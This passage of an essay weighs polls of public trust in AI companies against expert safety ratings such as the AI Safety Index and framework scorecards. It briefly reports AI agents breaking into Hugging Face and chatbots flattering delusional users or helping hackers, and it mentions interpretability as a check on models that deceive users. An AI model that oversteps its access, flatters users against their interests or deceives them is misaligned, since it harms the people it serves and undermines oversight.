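| xAI | 80% | about 9% | 11% | about −2 | −5.5 | about 45% |

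(The sums and the last column are arithmetic on the published shares, and the changes run from April 2025 to April 2026.)

OpenAI, Meta AI and Anthropic have almost the same net trust. But many people trust Meta AI and nearly as many distrust it, while most people don't know Anthropic. Among those who had an opinion, Anthropic did better than the other two, though people who have a view of a little-known company are unlikely to be typical.

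Seven of the ten AI brands that Laughlin compares lost net trust over the year, and only Gemini gained sizeably. Anthropic's 1.4-point gain could easily be chance. Morning Consult interviews between 700 and 5,000 people per brand each month, and even with 5,000 in both months, the sampling error on that change would be about ±2 points. Gemini may be benefiting from Google's name. Laughlin makes that argument about Japan, where Google Search is the most trusted brand.

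The other prominent ranking is the Axios Harris Poll 100, which the news site Axios publishes with the polling firm Harris. According to Axios (2026), Harris first asked 6,226 Americans in December 2025 to name the companies with the best and worst reputations. From 13 February to 3 March 2026, it then asked a second sample of 18,523 people to rate the 100 companies named most often. People rated only companies they were very or somewhat familiar with, and each company received about 325 ratings. Axios reports that Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. OpenAI also came 68th when it entered the ranking two years earlier, with a score of 71.8, according to Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024).

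A third poll's results are much bleaker. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release from an advisory firm, reports a survey of 1,566 registered voters that the pollster co/efficient conducted by mobile text and landline from 2 to 4 May. Negative views outnumbered positive ones by 20 to 42 points for Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI, while positive views led by an average of 20 points for Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft.

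Within about three months, different polls found Anthropic to be one of the most admired companies in America, mildly trusted, and disliked by a wide margin. Much of the disagreement probably comes from who answered. Harris excluded people who didn't know the company, while Morning Consult let them say they didn't know it. In the Veleonis sample, 60% used AI tools rarely or never, and non-users tend to dislike AI companies more. Veleonis also sells advice to companies with image problems, so it has some interest in finding such problems, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

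Ratings of company leaders raise a similar problem. In the same Veleonis poll, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had a net rating of −33 and Sam Altman of OpenAI had −51. But young people seemed to rank them the other way round in an August 2026 survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 by CNBC and Generation Lab. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" and reports that 69% distrusted Altman and 70% distrusted Elon Musk. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names* reports that about 76% distrusted Amodei. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, with 35% saying they trusted him and 65% saying they didn't. Those figures add up to 100%, which suggests that there was no "don't know" option. If so, people who had never heard of Amodei had to choose, and "don't trust" is the natural answer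 about a stranger. I would therefore not read the 76% as a judgement that he is more reckless than Musk.

### What a reputation score mixes together

The Harris score combines several dimensions of reputation. Axios lists trust, character, business trajectory and relevance (how meaningful and present a company is in society), and Sherwood News adds products and services. A company could score well on nearly all of these while testing its models badly. Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies rely on, ranked first in 2024 and fourth in 2026, but very few people would interpret those rankings as public approval of its work on AI safety.

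Harris also changed its formula in 2026, adding relevance and dropping growth, innovation, values and good causes. It says the average company's score differs by only 0.1 points from the score under the old formula, which is reassuring for the ranking as a whole. But an average across 100 companies can hide larger changes for a few of them, and the new formula could still have affected the gap between Republicans and Democrats. If they disagreed about OpenAI's "values", for example, dropping that item would change the gap.

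Morning Consult's phrase "do the right thing" is just as broad. It could mean protecting people's data, paying artists, telling the truth or refusing to release a dangerous model.

The Veleonis poll came closer to measuring views on safety by asking which of eight companies voters trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Most voters (59%) chose none or were unsure. Google led with 10%, far below the 54% who named it when the subject was online search, so its good reputation evidently doesn't extend very far into AI. None of these polls asked people to rate how cautious or reckless the companies are, so Anthropic's higher marks don't show that people consider it more cautious.

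### Trust in the industry

Pollsters can ask about the whole industry to avoid naming companies that respondents don't know. From 17 to 23 February, Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan research organisation, asked Americans how much confidence they had "in U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". The sample was 5,119 adults, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*.

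| Answer | August 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 2% | 2% |
| Quite a bit | 6% | 6% |
| Some | 24% | 25% |
| Not too much | 39% | 38% |
| None | 20% | 21% |
| Not sure | 8% | 6% |

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) shows that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% over roughly the same period, though the questions differed slightly between the two years. Confidence in companies barely moved. The question about confidence also covers any US company that uses AI, including a bank or a hospital chain, so the answers aren't strictly about AI developers.

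Morning Consult asked about the developers more directly in a separate survey of 1,048 adults on 6 May. Only 13% agreed that AI companies are sincerely interested in limiting the harms of their products, and 33% agreed that they dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk. No favourable statement in the survey got more than 31%, so the 13% doesn't mean that everyone else thinks the companies are insincere. Still, only one favourable statement got less agreement, which was that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy.

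One of the companies, Anthropic (2026), commissioned the largest survey by far. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over online from 1 November to 11 December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts.

This puts the companies below the government, whereas two other polls put them above it. Pew found that 59% had little or no confidence in companies and 67% had little or none in the government. Laughlin gives AI companies a net score of −14 for using AI responsibly and the federal government −28. The results probably differ because Anthropic asked about making decisions, and someone can think the government incompetent and still not want companies to decide. Similarly, Verasight found that 49% thought the government should generally have the final say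 in safety disputes, while 15% thought the companies should.

Anthropic paid for this survey about AI companies, but the percentages are probably sound because YouGov did the fieldwork and weighted the results to match the population. Anthropic had more influence over which questions to ask and how to present the answers. It published the results in June 2026 on a page that also promotes its own proposals, including mandatory independent testing and a government power to block dangerous systems, and gave prominence to the 71% who want the government involved in AI. The 15% figure seems to go against Anthropic's interests, but it also helps the company argue for outside testing.

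Anthropic counted people as worried about a harm if they chose any of the top four points on a five-point scale, so the 64% who worry about job loss include the mildly concerned. The most popular way to make AI serve humanity, chosen by 47%, was to hold AI companies legally liable for harm. The page's summary of Anthropic's proposals doesn't include legal liability, which suggests the company didn't publish only flattering results.

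Other polls support the broad finding. Verasight found that 89% favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before release, although respondents could only support or oppose the idea, which tends to inflate support. In the Veleonis poll, 58% wanted more federal regulation. But Verasight also found that only 9% thought the regulations proposed by AI companies were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Anthropic's survey doesn't report ratings of individual companies, so it can't show whether people make an exception for Anthropic.

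### Other countries

Morning Consult tracks ChatGPT in 28 countries, more than any other AI brand. These are some of the net trust scores Laughlin gives.

| Country | All adults | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 80.4 | 80.6 | 72.1 |
| India | 72.5 | 70.5 | 72.3 |
| South Korea | 47.1 | 42.3 | 52.4 |
| Germany | 21.8 | 29.6 | 8.3 |
| Japan | 21.0 | 24.6 | 15.8 |
| US | 18.0 | 12.9 | 10.3 |
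| UK | 11.2 | 14.8 | −6.5 |
| Sweden | 10.5 | 16.1 | 5.0 |
| Netherlands | 10.0 | 20.6 | −6.7 |
| Australia | 6.7 | 4.4 | −8.9 |
| Canada | 3.0 | 1.6 | −7.2 |

Laughlin concludes that distrust is almost entirely a problem of the English-speaking developed world. The US, UK, Canada and Australia average 9.7, about 30 points below the other 24 countries. I think this overstates the role of language. More people trust ChatGPT than distrust it in all four countries, and Sweden and the Netherlands score lower than the UK. The seven EU countries in the series average about 20, close to Japan. Compared with other rich countries, then, the English-speaking ones are around 10 points lower, and most of the 30-point difference is between richer and poorer countries. (South Korea and Saudi Arabia are rich and trusting, so wealth can't be the whole explanation.)

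English-language news might account for some of the remaining 10 points. Laughlin links the fall in American trust after October 2025 to headlines about layoffs, deepfakes, and chatbots' effects on privacy and mental health. Canadians and Australians would have seen many of the same stories, but so would plenty of Indians and Nigerians, and British trust in ChatGPT rose by 4.6 points over the year. An ageing population doesn't explain the difference, since Canadians under 30 score only 1.6, against an average of 38.2 for under-30s across all the countries.

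The samples may exaggerate the contrast. In the US, trust in AI brands is much higher among high earners and people in cities, so if the panels in poorer countries lean towards such people, those countries' scores will be too high. People in different countries may also use the answer options differently, and Morning Consult didn't include vignettes to check for this. This problem affects changes within a country less, because the way people answer shifts slowly. Among the 15 countries for which Laughlin lists changes, trust in ChatGPT fell only in the US, Canada and Australia, and trust in Gemini rose in all 15.

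The answer also depends on whether pollsters ask about a product or an industry. Britons trust ChatGPT on balance, but 59% had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies in a YouGov survey. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reported the result in October 2026, some months after AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. The unfavourable share was 52% for arms manufacturers and 64% for social media companies. Tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

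In Britain, 76% of people who never use AI had an unfavourable opinion of the companies, compared with 34% of daily users. Experience might improve people's opinions, or people who dislike the companies might avoid their products, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations. Americans use chatbots more than they did in 2024 but have no more confidence in companies.

### Why Republicans and Democrats disagree about OpenAI

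The partisan gap is the difference between Republicans' and Democrats' average ratings of a company. In the Harris poll, OpenAI's gap grew from 1 point in 2024 to 12 points in 2026, with Republicans more favourable both times, according to Axios. Anthropic's gap was 1 point. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) reports an average gap of 2.3 points among the ten best-rated companies.

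These numbers are rough because each company received so few ratings. If I assume that about 110 of OpenAI's 325 raters came from each party and that individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the gap between the parties would be about 5 points. OpenAI's gap would still exceed that margin, but Anthropic's true gap could be as large as 6 points, even though the measured gap is 1.

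John Gerzema, the chief executive of Harris, said that AI firms except Anthropic had "all shifted to the right". But The Washington Times (2026) notes that Anthropic first entered the ranking in 2026, so nobody knows whether it shifted. The familiarity rule may also raise its score. Fewer Republicans have heard of Anthropic, and those who rate it may be more interested in technology than the average Republican.

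One explanation of the gap is that President Donald Trump has embraced the AI industry, and his supporters may have followed him while his opponents moved away. Party views on government regulation of AI shifted in a similar way within 18 months. In August 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%, according to Pew Research Center. In 2024, nearly equal shares of Republicans (60%) and Democrats (59%) had low confidence in companies. Morning Consult's figures are also consistent with this explanation. Average net trust in AI brands was 19.2 among people who approve of Trump and 7.1 among those who disapprove, a wider difference than the one between Republicans (18.8) and Democrats (10.9).

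The timing fits less well with the idea that Democrats were simply reacting to a president who likes AI, because their trust should then have dropped early in 2025. Laughlin shows it peaking in October 2025, nine months into Trump's term, and then falling from above 12 to 7.4 by April 2026, while Republicans' trust stayed near 18. Something later must have contributed, perhaps widely reported layoffs or particular things the companies and the administration did together.

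The politics of company leaders clearly matter for xAI. Slingshot Strategies found that people's opinion of Grok depended less on the product than on what they already thought of Musk, although the interviewers had just asked what they thought of him owning it. Leaders' politics are a weaker general explanation, because Axios reports widening gaps for TikTok, Nvidia, Meta and X as well as OpenAI, and it would be a coincidence if five sets of leaders had separately put Democrats off. Democrats may see the leaders as one group of rich men close to the president, but then the leaders' politics are hard to separate from the president's stance.

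The third possibility is that Democrats rate the companies lower because they worry more about safety. Some evidence suggests that they do worry more, but mostly about work. In the Harris poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages, and The Harris Poll attributes Democrats' growing scepticism largely to jobs, economic disruption and the concentration of power in a few companies. The difference was smaller in Anthropic's survey, where 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans were worried about job loss. A five-point difference in worry seems too small to produce a 12-point gap in OpenAI's reputation, and it doesn't explain why that gap has grown since 2024.

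In a mid-February poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to trust AI itself. So at least part of the gap in views of the companies probably comes from attitudes to the technology. In Britain, YouGov found little difference between supporters of different parties. If left-wing voters were naturally warier of AI companies, that difference should appear in Britain too. I therefore think American politics, and Trump in particular, is the most likely main cause, and that fears about jobs have added to the gap since late 2025. Anthropic's small gap is consistent with this, since the company had quarrelled with the administration, though some raters probably answered before the quarrel peaked.

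Surveys that only ask for opinions can't settle the matter, because people who approve of Trump differ from those who don't in many other ways. An experiment that varies the name respondents see could do better. Verasight ran one on a related subject, a plan to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Half the respondents read that the plan came from Senator Bernie Sanders, and the other half that it came from "a Senator". Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it, a difference barely within the range that chance could produce. Verasight breaks the answers down by age but not by party, so we can't rule out that his name attracted Democrats and repelled Republicans in nearly equal numbers.

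## How AI researchers grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute asks specialists to read AI companies' safety frameworks and test results and grade the companies, and publishes the grades twice a year as the *AI Safety Index*. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Other raters put the leading companies in nearly the same order, but they use much of the same evidence as the institute, so their agreement is weaker support for the ranking than it seems. Surveys of the wider research community are harder to compare with the index because the recent ones ask about AI companies in general or about AI itself.

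### From evidence to grades

The index has 37 indicators in six domains. Some are narrow, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report safety flaws in its models. Others are broad, such as whether it has a credible strategy for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from company documents, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

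Seven reviewers then graded the companies, each in the domains closest to their expertise. Five are professors who work on AI: Stuart Russell, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Yi Zeng and David Krueger. Robert Trager directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for regulation. The reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator should count within a domain. The institute converted their letter grades to numbers on the American university scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

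| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Summer grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | F |
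| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | | F |

(The winter scores come from the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, and the changes are arithmetic.)

OpenAI's drop from a C+ to a C means very little. Its score fell by only 0.03, from just above 2.3, where a C+ starts, to just below it. If five reviewers graded a domain, a single reviewer giving OpenAI a C instead of a B would lower its domain average by 0.2 and its overall score by 0.03. The gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is even smaller, at 0.01.

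The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are too large to dismiss in this way. xAI fell most in governance and information sharing. It did not answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the first edition, which may help explain its fall. A missing response doesn't explain DeepSeek's fall, because DeepSeek answered neither the winter survey nor the summer one. Meta answered this time but not in winter, and it published a more detailed safety framework, so its rise may reflect better practice, better disclosure or both.

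The panel also changed, with two of the eight winter reviewers leaving and Trager joining. This could help explain some puzzling results. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, even though it withdrew its pause pledge in the same half-year and one reviewer thought the withdrawal had damaged safety frameworks everywhere. The new framework may have been better in other respects, since reviewers judged it the most detailed in the industry, or the reviewers who left may have been harsher graders.

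### Why Anthropic scored 2.66

These are the summer grades by domain for five of the companies.

| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
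| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

Anthropic's six letters give

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55

which is 0.11 below the published score. Rounding is the likely reason. The institute seems to treat each letter as a minimum, because 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), yet Anthropic got the C+. If the domain letters work in the same way, each of Anthropic's hides up to 0.3 or 0.4 of a point, and its exact average could be anywhere from 2.55 to just under 2.90. The other companies fit this pattern too. For all nine, the average of the letters is lower than the published score, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the institute rounded to the nearest grade.

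Weighting the domains equally matters more than the rounding. If existential safety counted twice, Anthropic's letters would average (15.3 + 1.3) ÷ 7, or about 2.37, compared with 2.55. On existential safety alone, Anthropic and OpenAI would each get a D+. There is a good argument for giving it extra weight, since a company's privacy practices won't matter much if it loses control of an AI that can threaten humanity. But reviewers of existential safety are partly judging plans for systems that do not exist yet, whereas in other domains they can look at what a company has done.

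Changing the weights hardly affects the order at the top, though. Anthropic has the best score in five of the six domains, OpenAI's letter grades match or beat Google DeepMind's in all six, and DeepMind's beat Meta's in all six. OpenAI would come first only if nearly all the weight went to risk assessment, the only domain it leads. In winter, Future of Life Institute reviewers gave Anthropic the best score in every domain, so no weighting could have put another company first. The ranking of the leading companies is therefore fairly robust, but the C+ depends on choices that other people could reasonably make differently.

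### What the reviewers objected to

The three leading companies scored above F for existential safety because of their past research and their support for outside researchers, but reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of them. Several reviewers doubted the technical methods that the companies rely on most. Interpretability researchers, for example, study what happens inside a model, which might reveal that it is deceiving its users. One reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention" and that this approach leaves out the setting in which people use the model.

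Another reviewer made a similar complaint about alignment, the attempt to make AI do what people intend. Chatbots that flatter a delusional user or help a hacker are arguably too obedient. This argument is somewhat persuasive against a company that presents alignment as its main safety strategy. It is weaker if alignment means serving people's real interests, since a model that encouraged a delusion would then not be aligned.

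In risk assessment, no company had run a human uplift trial on the model under review. In such a trial, researchers give some volunteers access to an AI and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well they perform a task, such as one related to making a weapon. Without a trial, a company has to guess from the model's test answers how much the model would help a real person. Reviewers also doubted the independence of outside testers, some of whom the companies pay. OpenAI disclosed that external testing finished only after the company had used the model widely inside its own offices, too late for testers to warn it about dangers to its staff and systems.

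One reviewer accused companies of safety-washing, arguing that they present their products as safer than their rivals' even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks. The domain grades partly support this. Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead of most companies overall, but their grades for existential safety are a little more than one point above an F on a four-point scale.

Events outside the laboratory lowered some grades. The institute added two indicators on current harms, one for major incidents and the other for military work, and the panel criticised Anthropic under the military indicator. Reviewers cited the lawsuit in which the family of Adam Raine blames ChatGPT for his death, a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, and reports that people had used Grok on a large scale to make sexual images of minors. Some of these are unproven claims in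 court. A company with hundreds of millions of users will also face more of them than a small one, and the institute's grading sheets don't adjust for that.

### What the index can't show

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns readers that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. The institute is also quite open about the weaknesses of its evidence. It cannot check most of what companies report and has to assume that they are telling the truth. It often can't tell whether a company has a poor safety process or just says little about a good one. How well a company protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) would be among the most useful things to know, but companies rarely disclose it. Safety culture is similarly hard to see from outside.

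Disclosure improves a company's grade in two ways. Ten indicators are about information sharing, and companies that publish more also give reviewers more to credit in the other domains. Transparency deserves some credit because it lets outsiders catch mistakes. But a company with excellent internal controls would do badly if it kept them secret, and one with careless staff might do well if it published impressive documents. Reviewers disagreed about how to grade companies that disclose little. In the governance domain, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies.

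The Chinese companies are also hard to grade, because American companies make many voluntary promises while Chinese ones deal mainly with regulators, who require measures such as security assessments before release and labels on AI-generated content. The institute therefore gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law, but it still told Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai that their ratings largely reflected the regulatory environment instead of "independent safety leadership". That makes sense in an index of what companies choose to do, though someone who only wants to know whether a model is safe may not care whether the company or the law deserves the credit. However, no binding Chinese national rule yet deals explicitly with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

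Because the individual grades are confidential, readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. A C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half gave an F. Publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain would mostly solve this without revealing who gave them.

The institute that publishes the index also campaigns for restrictions on AI. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely. The index's indicators include whether companies have endorsed that statement and whether they answered the institute's own survey. According to Fortune (2025), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, blamed the poor winter grades on a lack of regulation, which he thinks lets the race between companies override safety. A critic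 could fairly say that an organisation that wants regulation benefits when every company gets a bad grade.

Those two indicators can't have moved the scores much. If reviewers weighed the ten indicators on information sharing equally, each would be worth at most about 0.07 of a point overall. The institute's influence over the rest is harder to measure. It chose the panel, the indicators and the evidence, and it made existential safety one of the six domains, which it acknowledges differs from the leading governance frameworks. That last choice probably lowers every company's grade more than it changes the ranking.

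### Reassuring words and lobbying

The panel found that reassuring public statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial behavior or what they wanted from legislators. The institute concludes that a company's stated commitments are an unreliable guide to its safety practice.

Google DeepMind is the clearest case of a company whose lobbying conflicts with its stated concern about AI risk. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. Yet the company opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, and trade associations that include or represent Google opposed two later state bills, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315. Hassabis runs one part of Google and may have little control over its lobbying, and an association doesn't necessarily speak for each member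 on every bill. But Google could have publicly disagreed with its associations, and the grading sheets don't record it doing so.

OpenAI's record is more mixed. Sam Altman asked US senators in 2023 for federal licensing and external audits, but two years later told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but endorsed the Illinois bill. Its co-founder Greg Brockman helped found Leading the Future, a political group that has raised over $125 million to fight what it regards as burdensome regulation, including mandatory safety testing before release. OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly. The reviewers also accused OpenAI of opposing SB 53, but the institute's own grading sheet records no public stance on that bill, only a letter urging California's governor to align the state with federal and global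 rules. The letter could count as opposition in practice, but the report should have explained the difference.

The label "reassuring" fits Elon Musk poorly, since he told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all". xAI's behaviour does not match his alarm. He personally supported SB 1047, but xAI has taken no public position on most other legislation, and the panel found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team. The institute could also have included Anthropic in this finding, since it noted in its grading sheet that the company's unilateral commitments weakened as Amodei's warnings grew sharper.

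The panel noticed these gaps, but the index still counts openness and policy positions towards the same grade. To earn an A for information sharing, a company has to publish detailed disclosures, cooperate with outside evaluators, and advocate stronger safety standards in public and to legislators. A company that tests its models carefully will lose marks if it opposes a bill because it thinks the bill is badly written.

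### Do other ratings agree?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve companies only on their safety frameworks. It scores each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase like "may consider".

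Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 21%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 16%. Cohere was lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of experience. A more realistic target may be 54%, which a company would reach by copying the best existing practice on each criterion from its competitors.

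Unlike the institute, Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company can see where it lost marks. They make clear that they graded documents rather than conduct. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A framework can also earn marks for a threshold that is far too high to be useful. They assessed Anthropic's framework of May 2025, which still contained the pause pledge that the company later dropped.

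The two ratings agree on the top two companies, and both place xAI below Meta and DeepMind, but they are not independent. All the lead researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit whose indicators and evidence the institute uses for its own safety-frameworks domain. The institute also uses AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman that tracks companies' safety practices, as a source on technical research. Raters who share indicators and sources will tend to reach the same conclusions, and a company's misleading documents may mislead all of them.

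The ratings still differ on Meta and DeepMind. AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the institute's panel also preferred DeepMind by a wide margin, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. They explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, whereas DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. The broader ratings also credit published research and model cards, where DeepMind is stronger. These differences seem to explain the disagreement, although the institute's reviewers also preferred DeepMind on frameworks alone. Those reviewers read later versions of both frameworks and could weigh the indicators as they liked.

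The comparison also suggests that Anthropic's reputation as the most careful company rests partly on how it is organised and how much it publishes, and only slightly on its plans for the most dangerous systems. It barely beats OpenAI on written commitments, and the two have the same letter grades for risk assessment and existential safety. Its biggest advantage in the index is in governance, where it leads by a full grade point. It also leads by 0.7 on current harms and 0.6 on information sharing.

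SaferAI had a conflict of interest over a different company, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. It helped write G42's framework, which then came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but readers should probably discount that result.

Percentages from different ratings can't be compared directly. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at the University of Cambridge, gave Google DeepMind 75% and Meta 48% for their safety policies before DeepMind had published the framework that Stelling and colleagues later scored at 20%. The lower score doesn't mean DeepMind became less careful, because the two ratings used different tests. The Leverhulme Centre marked responses on a set list of policies, while Stelling and colleagues asked whether a framework would satisfy someone used to nuclear safety.

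### Counting safety research

Another way to judge companies is to count their safety research. One informal count covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, up to 2025. A language model judged from each title whether the work was about safety. OpenAI did better than its reputation suggests. Its share of safety research had grown, while Anthropic's had fallen markedly. Someone who knew only these figures might think the two companies were about equally committed to safety.

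The count is limited evidence of how much each company invests in safety. It left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which contains many posts that never appear on its main research page. Companies also rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so the count can't show what share of all their research is about safety. DeepMind publishes a lot of ordinary science, which makes its safety share look small. A post that took a week counts as much as one that took a year. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies also overlapped or nearly did. The count is a useful warning that some of the evidence behind Anthropic's early reputation may no longer hold, but the share of staff time or computing power that each company gives to safety would be far more informative.

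### What researchers in general think

Seven reviewers can't represent the tens of thousands of people who do AI research. The best survey of how they regard individual companies is quite old. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal) (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

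Among companies, researchers trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft most. They trusted Facebook least of the American companies and also gave Chinese companies low scores. Anthropic was not rated because it did not exist yet. Researchers trusted scientific associations more than any company, scoring them above 2.0. Researchers working in America gave the US military only 0.73, compared with 1.56 from the American public.

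The order looks similar to that of the 2026 index, with OpenAI and DeepMind well above Meta and the Chinese companies. This may be because the companies' habits or their reputations have lasted. In the survey, researchers who had taken their first degree in China trusted Chinese companies more than researchers who had studied in America did. That should worry anyone assembling a panel. Only one of the institute's seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in China.

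More recent evidence on trust covers companies as a group. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center study, compared ordinary Americans with about a thousand AI experts. eWeek reports that 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The experts trust the companies hardly any more than the public does, even though experts are usually much more optimistic about the technology. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Pew's Eileen Yam said the two groups share doubts about both company and government control of AI.

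The 55% figure depends heavily on who replied. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of those at private companies. If those were the only two groups, an average of 55% would mean about three university experts replied for every company expert, and an equal mix would have produced about 50%. The mix of men and women similarly affects the results of other questions. For example, 63% of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of female experts. Pew did not weight the experts' answers because nobody has reliable figures on the make-up of the whole profession.

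Academics and company staff may differ because people inside companies know about safety work that outsiders can't see, or because their jobs make them more forgiving. People who distrust the companies may also choose not to work for them. Pew's percentages can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Existential risk as the main worry

The largest survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), is more often cited for its findings on catastrophe. In June and July 2024, researchers at University College London invited nearly 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers to take part. They analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. They sorted the written answers to one question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", into about 50 categories.

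| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Big technology companies | 2.1% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the "AI safety" movement's focus on speculative dangers. The figure does show that extinction is not what most researchers think of first. But someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction might still name misinformation as their main worry because it is happening now. The categories also split related answers. Adding alignment and control, advanced AI, human disempowerment and unspecified safety fears to existential risk would give 12%, or less if some answers fell into several categories. A 12% share would still be a minority,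 but it would be larger than any single category in the table.

About 5% of researchers who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. The survey did not define artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

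O'Donovan and colleagues criticise an earlier survey of 2,778 researchers, which asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly severe. They say it treated researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge and that its organisers focus on existential risk. The criticism is reasonable, since a question about extinction prompts people to take extinction seriously. But an open question can't show how seriously people take a danger they didn't mention, so neither survey can replace the other.

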